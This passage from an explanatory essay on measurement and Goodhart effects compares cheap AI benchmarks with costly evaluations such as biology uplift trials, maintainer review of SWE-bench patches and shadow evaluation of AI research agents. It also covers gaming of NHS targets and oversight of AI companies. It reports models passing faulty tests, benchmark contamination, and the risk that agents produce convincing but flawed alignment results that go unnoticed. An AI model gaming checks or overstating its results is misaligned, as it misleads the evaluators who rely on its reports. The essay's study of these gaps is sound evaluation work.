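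Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

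The experiment shows that AI agents can make progress on failures that already have good tests. It included no problems without a score, so it cannot show how agents would do on them. It also records only one team's choice at one time, so it cannot show that researchers are abandoning problems without a score.

It does suggest how a shift could happen. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers that trained the models, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If a laboratory split its budget equally between agents working on scored problems and people working on the rest, it would get about 37.5 hours of agents' work for every hour of human work. Most of its results might then concern scored problems, even though it never moved any money. The laboratory could instead leave the scored problems to agents and move its researchers to the others.

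### Starting with measurable problems

Safety programmes have good reason to work first on problems that have scores. Deception and leaks of private information can harm people now, and a hidden benchmark can reveal that a promising fix does not work, which researchers may otherwise miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no clear standard of success and are hard to supervise. Even without trying to deceive anyone, AI agents working on them could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents noticed. On that view, giving agents the unscored problems too early could do more harm than leaving them alone for a while.

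BP also had good reason to reduce injuries, but it mistakenly treated its success in reducing them as evidence about the risk of explosions. Chen and colleagues avoid the equivalent mistake by warning that results on their ten failures do not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

A safety programme that starts with measurable problems drifts if those problems gradually take up effort needed for problems that are harder to measure. An activity audit of safety research could detect this by tracking the share of staff time, money and computing that goes to each problem every year. Neither Yu and colleagues' survey nor Chen and colleagues' experiment provides these yearly figures.

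Researchers keep building benchmarks, so the share of work on problems that have one would rise even if nobody changed what they worked on. An evaluator could avoid this by sorting problems according to whether they had a benchmark in a fixed year, such as 2022.

A stronger test would track research on problems before and after they gained a benchmark. If that research grew after the benchmark appeared, while research on similar problems without one shrank, the benchmark probably drew effort away from those problems. The evaluator would also have to check whether the research was already growing, since people tend to build benchmarks for problems already attracting interest.

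Yu and colleagues have already published their classification of all 210 benchmarks, so anyone could sort them by release year and see whether newer ones test a wider range of risks. That would show how benchmarks have changed, but not how researchers divide their time. Published papers would cover more of the work, though they omit whatever companies keep private. The most useful evidence would be laboratories' own records of staff and computing time, going back to before the benchmarks appeared.

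## How far cheap AI tests agree with costly ones

A laboratory can run a benchmark on each new model within days, while a trial with human participants may take a year to prepare. Relying on the benchmark is reasonable if both would lead to the same decision. But benchmark scores can differ from the results of a slower, more expensive measure of the same ability, and researchers have measured such gaps in laboratory biology, programming and AI research.

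A constant gap between a cheap test and a costly one does little harm. If experienced programmers always accepted half of the code that passed an automatic test, a developer could halve the test score to correct for it. A gap that differs between models or changes over time is harder to correct. Most of these studies compare two measures at one date, whereas the formula for inflated test scores compares gains. As a result, these studies can show that a cheap test is too generous, but seldom whether it has become more generous.

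### Written biology questions and laboratory work

Governments and AI companies worry that a language model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The quickest check is to give the model written questions, such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test, which are about solving problems that come up in work with viruses. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

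A model that knows the answers may still be little help to a novice who does not know what to ask. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of written and computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several models, and others had only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the virology test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts who had only the internet scored 22%.

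However, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Only ten people answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, so these averages depend heavily on a few individuals.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks, with a goal for each but no instructions. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a common laboratory virus. Staff assessed the samples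 without knowing which group they came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40% of the model group and 19% of the internet group would finish, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few finishers, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if models had doubled the odds of finishing.

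Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have reduced people's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Other results suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the group with models.

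Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models, but this is a ratio of odds, so it cannot be compared with the 1.4. The success rate in their study rose from 5% to 17%, a factor of about 3.4. This is above the interval for laboratory tasks, so the written tests probably overestimated how much these models would help a novice in a laboratory. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and because a success rate that starts at 55%, as in cell growing, cannot rise by a factor of 3.4.

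Participants' experiences may explain why the written and practical results differ. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a novice may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Some participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded a photograph to one. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

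The models dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Models have improved since then, and published laboratory trials of novices using 2026 models are hard to find. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much help a novice could get today.

A written test can cost more to create than a trial. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, the virology test an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, $2.9 million. The main saving comes from reusing the questions, because repeating a trial takes new participants and several more weeks. Four new leading models came out while this trial was running.

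### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers a closer comparison because people can judge the same work that an automatic test has scored. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems that programmers fixed in open-source software. A model reads a description of the problem and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. A program then runs tests the model has not seen.

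METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison of automatic tests with human review, using 18 tasks from two software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly.

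METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed. The original programmers had taken about 1.3 hours per task, so an unfinished patch could still save time. The two projects have unusually strict standards, and METR's staff may have judged the patches differently from the projects' own maintainers.

METR (2026) answered that objection by asking four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified problems in three projects. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

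Human judgement is evidently noisy too. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. The adjusted approval rate still averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after comments. METR does not conclude that models can't write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

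### When the automatic test is wrong

Automatic tests can also reject good work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a model that fixed the problem correctly but chose another name would fail.

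The engineers chose these problems because o3 had trouble with them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty ones make up about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They reviewed 31 patches, for 27 problems, that had failed the automatic tests, and found a valid patch for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct answer, on problems chosen for their difficulty, while the maintainers judged the patches themselves. A patch can be wrong even when its test would also reject a correct one.

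OpenAI also found that some models had seen the problems before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the project had added in a later version. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for some tasks each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. This is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to their scores.

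OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated check followed by a researcher's review found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, while a separate team of engineers found them in 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

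The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. Some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Models may also have passed broken tasks by guessing unstated requirements or remembering the original fix.

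### Research questions without a score

A passing test at least shows that a patch does something useful. Open-ended research may have no automatic test. Developers can measure how well an agent improves a known score, or submit its papers to a conference, but neither is a good measure of research ability. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

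Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a more demanding method that they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

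The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with human help only for logistics such as a bug in the agent software. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early and presented the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use.

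Chen and colleagues used the same model as Kirgis and colleagues, and their agents outperformed human researchers' ideas. But those agents had a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as an answer. Success on scored problems may therefore be a poor guide to success on open ones, although the two studies also differed in their questions, time limits and judges.

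The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. But some of the faults did not depend on their taste, such as both papers exceeding the conference's page limit. A second test on one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, gave similar results. Two papers are still a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more with newer models.

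The agents also had AI reviewers, a cheap substitute for expert judgement. Reviews by a copy of the agent's own model never recommended acceptance and raised many of the experts' objections. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the study cannot show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Why the measures disagree

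A gap between a cheap test and a costly one can have at least four causes, each of which calls for a different check.

| Cause | Effect on the cheap score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The test is faulty | Too low if it rejects correct answers, too high if it accepts wrong ones | Have experts examine the tests |
| The model saw the items in training | Usually too high | Use new items of similar difficulty |
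| Developers optimise toward the score | Too high, and more so as the pressure continues | Follow the gap from before the pressure began |
| The test measures something different | Too high or too low | Compare what the two measures require |

Goodhart's effect, in the strict sense, occurs only when someone optimises for the score. Written questions would have been a poor test of laboratory skill even if no company had ever tried to raise its score. Benchmark problems can end up in a model's training data simply because developers train on public code. Their inclusion counts as optimisation if a developer adds them on purpose to get a better result.

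Ulurmak and Kurban similarly argue in their survey that a mismatch alone does not identify the type of Goodhart effect behind it. Researchers also need evidence of the mechanism, such as a gap that grows as developers train harder against the test. The inflated scores in Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark runs are such evidence.

The evidence from programming is weaker. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers' approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available when released. In one of the three projects, the gap appeared to narrow. Even a clear widening could have come from models seeing more of the problems in training.

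Optimisation is still a plausible cause. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding answers that pass automatic checks, and METR suggested in 2025 that this may improve what the checks cover faster than it improves documentation or readability. But in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents did not appear to hide or misrepresent results to make their papers more attractive, and they dropped their more marketable claims when experiments failed. Their papers fell short mainly because research requires judgement that a scored engineering task may not test.

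Several causes can act at once, and some can offset others. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 programming tasks, but maintainers would accept only 40 of its patches. Engineers repair the tests, and the model now passes 75, so the faulty tests had made the gap look five points smaller. On 100 new tasks of the same difficulty, it passes 60 and maintainers again accept 40. Earlier exposure to the original tasks therefore accounts for about 15 points. The other 20 could come from optimisation or from a difference between what the tests measure and what maintainers require. If similar models had shown a gap of 18 points before developers began training on such tests, optimisation would explain at most about two.

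### What cheap tests can still show

Cheap tests are often better at ruling out bad work than at confirming that work is good. METR's maintainers would have accepted about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, after the adjustment for noise. They also reviewed patches that failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid one for only one problem. A programmer could sensibly discard the patches that fail and read the ones that pass.

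When models did worse than experts on written biology tests, companies could use the low scores as evidence that a model was unlikely to be much help with a dangerous project. Models now do better than experts on most of these tests, but a high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the model's knowledge in a laboratory.

Ruling out a danger this way works only if the test doesn't understate ability. A safety team might decide that a model needs no extra safeguards because it fails most of the difficult tasks in a test, when many of those tasks are faulty. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified scores to compare models, and says that tracking coding ability is part of its framework for managing severe risks. Faulty tasks could therefore make a company too relaxed about a model, while high scores from a model that saw the problems in training could make it too cautious.

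Scores from cheap tests can also carry over to new tasks. On METR's existing benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people around an hour. On 18 new METR tasks, which took people 1.3 hours on average, it passed the tests on 38%. The new tasks were slightly longer, so the results agree reasonably well, though with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 57%.

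Benchmarks also often agree with one another, so a model that does well on one will probably do well on the next. METR notes that scores appear highly correlated across subjects, and Ren and colleagues used such agreement to build their single measure of capability. But two written tests can agree because both leave out the same practical skills, so their agreement cannot replace a comparison with laboratory work.

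Even a sound benchmark becomes less informative as models approach its limit. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning they could barely separate the best models. Such a benchmark may still distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but it is little help in choosing between two leading models or measuring the past year's progress.

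## When targets improve results, and what limits drift

Targets can also improve a service. Some of the strongest evidence comes from the National Health Service (NHS) in England, where long waits for hospital treatment had been a problem for 40 years. In 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 no patient should wait more than 18 months for inpatient treatment. It then lowered the limit in steps to six months by December 2005.

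England already had an 18-month limit in the late 1990s, but without strong sanctions. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other services such as ambulances. Managers whose trusts did badly could lose their jobs, while successful ones got more freedom from central control. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror".

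The rest of the United Kingdom did not adopt the system. By March 2003, hospitals in England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, 10% of patients on the list had waited that long, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) checked the improvement using the records of treated patients. They subtracted the change in Scotland's waits from the change in England's, assuming that the two would have moved together without the targets, as they largely had before. By this estimate, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. Scottish waits lengthened over the period, so part of the 55 days is an increase that England is assumed to have avoided. A separate comparison with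 Wales also found that the targets reduced waiting.

English hospitals did not achieve this by treating fewer people. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, with no fall in emergency admissions and no sign that hospitals were sending patients home sooner. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland. The fall in deaths may have had other causes, since English hospitals under more pressure from the target had similar death rates to the rest.

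Hospitals manipulated the lists to some extent. They could suspend or remove patients who were unfit or unavailable for treatment, who then no longer counted towards the target. For each extra percentage point of patients at risk of breaching the limit, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, but also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more. Some of these removals and suspensions may have been sensible tidying. But the death rates cover only people who reached hospital, so they cannot show what happened to those who dropped off the list.

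Propper and colleagues suggest several reasons why the policy worked. Almost everyone agreed that waits were too long, so the target may have given staff a shared purpose. The government announced the falling limits years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise. It also spent more on health, although adjusting for spending did not remove the effect.

### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

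Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming that were common in Soviet industry, and look for them in the NHS.

A *ratchet effect* occurs when officials base next year's target on this year's result. Managers who expect to stay in their jobs then have a reason to deliver less than they could. According to a Soviet saying, "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". If the council bases the tutoring charity's next target on the number of sessions it delivers now, the charity may prefer to stop at 6,100 even if it could deliver 7,000.

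When everyone faces the same target, those below it try harder, but those above it can let their performance slip. This is called a *threshold effect*. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some allegedly met this target by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which would have left rural patients waiting longer.

*Output distortion* means reaching a target at the expense of important work that nobody measures. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

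Reducing one of these effects can make another worse. A separate target for each charity, based on its own record, keeps pressure on the best ones but encourages them to hold back. A single target for all of them removes that reason to hold back, but gives the best charities nothing to aim for.

### What a met target can conceal

When a trust reports that it has met a target, officials cannot tell from the report which of four things has happened.

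| What happened | Example from the NHS | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The service improved | More planned admissions and shorter waits | Compare with places that had no target |
| Uncounted work got worse | Delayed follow-up appointments for eye patients | Measure care that has no target |
| Staff met the target but defeated its purpose | Doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, so many local services refused to book further ahead | Ask patients, or follow one through the whole process |
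| Somebody altered the data | Ambulance response times "corrected" to under eight minutes | Audit the original records |

An inspection body found signs of such corrections in a third of ambulance trusts. Their records had suspiciously many responses at eight minutes and too few just after. The definition of a life-threatening emergency was loose enough that some trusts put fewer than 10% of calls in that category and others more than 50%.

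Ambulances probably did get faster. The 75% target dated from 1996, and in 1999–2000 some trusts reached only 40%. By the end of the target's first year as a key target for star ratings, the worst trust reported nearly 70%. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported progress across the NHS was genuine. The later comparison with Scotland suggests that much of the fall in hospital waiting was real. Bevan sided with the government in a 2009 debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, and argued that targets had brought real improvements.

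### The four-hour emergency target

The target that attracted most suspicion required accident and emergency (A&E) departments, by the end of 2004, to send almost every patient home or to a hospital bed within four hours. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than four hours. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were coming. But in a 2004–05 survey, 77% of patients reported a stay of under four hours, while the official figure was 96%. Inspectors also found that patients had waited outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them in time.

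*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) examined data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006 for signs of harm. Waiting times fell dramatically, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of any side effect that critics had predicted. Some of the predicted problems were less common where waiting times had fallen more. One of their explanations is that different kinds of performance can reinforce each other, as may have happened with rewarded and unrewarded school subjects in the Indian bonus trial.

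By contrast, *Playing the Game of Outcomes-based Performance Management* (Lowe and Wilson, 2017) reviews interview research from several countries in which public service staff described gaming as routine. Lowe and Wilson mention possible weaknesses in Kelman and Friedman's tests, such as checking only one version of each kind of gaming, but they think both bodies of evidence should be taken at face value. Both could be right about the emergency target if gaming was widespread but usually did little damage, or if hospital data do not record the kind of damage it did.

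A later study, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), found large distortions and a large benefit in the same departments. Its records, from 2011 to 2013, showed a large spike in departures just before four hours. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cites an earlier analysis in which 66% of patients admitted from A&E to a ward left A&E in the last ten minutes before the deadline. The study compared its records with an estimate of what would have happened without the target. Under the target, doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, apparently in some cases only to meet the deadline, and this raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. But affected patients waited 19 minutes less, and 14% fewer of them died within 30 days.

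The estimate is valid only if the patients whom staff hurried through were no healthier than similar patients who waited longer. Their recorded characteristics suggest that they were no healthier, though records may miss something that a doctor can see. Deaths fell most among the groups whose waits fell most, and not among those with the largest rise in admissions. According to VoxEU's summary of the study, this comparison is not causal. If the main estimate is right, abolishing the target because it distorted decisions would have led to more deaths.

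### Weaker stakes

Lowering the reward for a count gives staff less reason to neglect everything else. In the forty-hour example, a small reward did little harm because the team still cared about the children. But targets can go unmet when the stakes are weak. In England, the ambulance target and the 18-month limit both existed for years before anyone enforced them, and many patients went on waiting.

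Stakes can also be hard to lower. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) point out in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* that job-training centres prized even small awards for the recognition they brought. A council that halves a bonus but still publishes a league table may therefore have lowered the stakes very little.

Another approach is to judge programmes rather than people. Campbell thought evaluators should refuse to use their methods to judge individual administrators or clients, partly because people whose careers are at risk can sabotage an evaluation. He also wanted reformers to promise less. If they justified a programme by the seriousness of the problem, they could admit failure and try something else. His critics replied that staff would make only a half-hearted effort on a programme whose leader doubted it.

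Managers can also set goals for learning instead of results. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* describes an experiment in which 61% of people with a goal for results exaggerated how well they had done, compared with 44% of those with a goal for learning. That reduction is useful, but exaggeration was still common among people with learning goals.

### Several indicators

A second indicator can show the harm done by pursuing the first. If the council counts sessions and also tests reading, it may notice when shorter sessions teach less. Campbell expected this to help, but Ridgway doubted it. The experiments on surrogation and on AI agents working toward several benchmarks give Campbell some support.

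The NHS star ratings are better evidence for Ridgway's view. They drew on about 50 kinds of target, yet a trust with the top rating, three stars, could contain a dangerously bad clinical service. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults. Adding indicators does not help if they all miss the same thing, and in a single combined score, good results in one area can hide bad results in another. Collecting data for each indicator also takes staff time.

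Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between measures that work like dials, which officials can read directly, and measures that work like tin openers, which only show where to start looking. Most measures are tin openers. A hospital's raw death rate is one example, since a high rate may mean bad surgeons or very sick patients. Weaker indicators like this can reasonably prompt a visit, but they should not decide a manager's pay.

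### Measures that staff cannot predict

Staff can prepare for a test if they know its date and content. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when officials measured A&E waits. Bevan and Hood therefore suggest that officials publish the rules in advance but keep some of the details uncertain until afterwards. For example, drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on.

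The council could publish a list of ten things that a good tutoring charity does, and each June choose two at random to examine. A charity that neglects three of the ten has a 53% chance of being caught in any year (1 − 7/10 × 6/9), and a 90% chance over three years. This makes neglect risky even though the council examines only two of the ten each year.

The drawback is that results from different years can't be compared, because they cover different things. A charity may also have bad luck in the draw, so the council should be slow to cut a grant after one poor result. Direct evidence is scarce. Courty and Marschke proposed checking trainees' employment on a random date, but they studied the dates that JTPA actually used.

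### Random audits

Auditing records makes lying risky. If a false claim earns a charity £10,000 and the council audits one charity in five, the penalty has to exceed £50,000 for the charity to expect to lose money by making the claim, assuming that the audit always exposes it. Auditors can check a sample of the records. If 5% of the entries in a register are false, an auditor who checks 60 entries at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

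Spot checks at 41 English trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier inquiry found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At five of the nine, the changes were discovered only after pressure from outsiders.

These inquiries were occasional, and nobody systematically audited the data behind the star ratings. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole", and note that a cynic might think the lack of audits suited a government that wanted good figures. Audits cost money, and they miss ordinary drift because it leaves the records accurate.

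### Outside evaluators

Evaluators have less reason to overlook bad results if they don't benefit from good ones. In the Soviet system, officials who supervised factories depended on the same indicators as the factory managers, so they tolerated gaming or even encouraged it. Campbell thought researchers should study the arrangements that had exposed corrupted measures and build similar ones into new programmes. An outside evaluator had exposed the coaching in Texarkana, and in a later American experiment with performance contracts the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog. A union may have its own reasons for finding fault with a contractor, but those reasons also make it likely to search carefully for problems.

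The clearest evidence for using outside evaluators comes from New York, where suspicious scores just above the pass mark disappeared once teachers marked papers from other schools. Exam marking is simple to hand over, but a hospital or laboratory is much harder for an outsider to understand, and the evaluator needs its cooperation to see anything. The evaluator's independence also depends on who pays and who can end the contract. England had many health inspectors and regulators in the 2000s, but most had only limited independence from the government.

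### Regular redesign

Staff learn a measure's weaknesses by working with it every day. Heckman and colleagues conclude that officials should expect to revise their rules regularly, and that this takes more investment than governments have usually assumed.

The four-hour A&E target was revised before it was fully in force. Public Finance's *A&E waiting time target welcomed by doctors* (2003) reports that hospitals had moved some patients out of A&E while they still needed specialist treatment there. The Department of Health promised a list of clinical exceptions, which doctors welcomed. In 2010 the government also lowered the share of patients that hospitals had to deal with within four hours from 98% to 95%.

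Every exception gives staff another category to move awkward cases into. New rules also make results harder to compare with earlier ones, as American states found when they changed their tests. Officials create a ratchet if they use each revision to raise the target to last year's best result.

### Expert judgement

Experts on a visit can notice things that no indicator covers. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Staff were distressed by the deaths, and Bevan and Hood think a visit might have uncovered the problem, which statistics alone did not. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors almost always get a useful tip from a member of staff.

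Campbell wanted evaluators to collect the opinions of staff, clients and their families systematically. If these contradicted the numbers, he thought evaluators should distrust the numbers until they understood why. But he was scathing about a plan to send five anthropologists to study one American school system for five years. They had never studied another American school system, arrived after the reform had begun, and had no similar one to compare it with. However perceptive they were, he doubted that they could tell which changes the reform had caused.

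A stronger objection is that judgement is less transparent than a number and easier to distort. A rejected charity can check a count of sessions, but it cannot easily check an inspector's impression that its tutors lack warmth. Inspectors may favour people they know, or soften a report after a friendly lunch. They also disagree with one another, as reviewers of software patches and conference papers did.

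Numbers also depend on judgement, though fewer people look for it there. Somebody had to decide which ambulance calls were life-threatening, for example, and some trusts put calls in that category more than five times as often as others. An organisation can also make judgement easier to check by having two experts assess the same work separately and give written reasons, then publishing those reasons with the evidence, although a count will still be easier to verify. The objection to using judgement is therefore strongest where favouritism is the main danger and the count covers most of the job, and weakest where most of the important work is uncounted.

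### A protected budget

A funder can also set money aside for work that it does not count. The council might reserve a fifth of the tutoring grant for planning lessons and calling parents, and forbid the charity to spend it on sessions. This limits how much effort can move to sessions, however strong the reward for them is. It resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. If the hospital that delayed follow-up patients had reserved appointments for them, some might have kept their sight.

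Good trials of protected budgets are hard to find, and the idea has obvious weaknesses. Staff can relabel their hours, so the council would need an activity audit. Protected budgets also fund uncounted work even when it achieves nothing. The council could reduce that risk by having experts review the work every few years, without asking for an annual figure.

### Oversight of AI companies

The same remedies appear in recent plans for overseeing AI companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company intends to manage severe risks from its models. Version 3.0, in effect since February 2026, is built around published plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and assessments called Risk Reports. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

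When a test result can halt development, a company has a strong reason to find that its model falls just short of the threshold. Removing the automatic pause weakens that reason, but it also removes the protection the threshold was meant to provide. Written reports can include evidence that does not fit into a score, but the easiest things to count are whether reports appear on time and how many roadmap items are finished. It is more useful to know whether a report ever changed a decision about a model, which outsiders can check only if they can see the company's internal records.

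In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could hear from worried staff, as nursing home inspectors do, and see work that no benchmark covers. They could also come to share the company's outlook. A company could report how many evaluators it hosts or how many tests they run, but those are outputs. The evaluators' value will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish their findings without the company's permission, and whether the company can dismiss them for doing so.

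From 2028, Illinois law will require annual audits, which are harder for companies to abandon than voluntary pledges. But companies can prepare for a yearly audit on a known date, as hospitals did for their measurement period, so auditors would learn more by also checking a random sample of test records at other times. Audits will produce a simple count of which companies passed. If auditors check only that companies followed their own safety policies, a company with an undemanding policy could pass every year. To find out whether the tests can detect a dangerous model, auditors would need technical experts and the freedom to run tests that the company has not seen.
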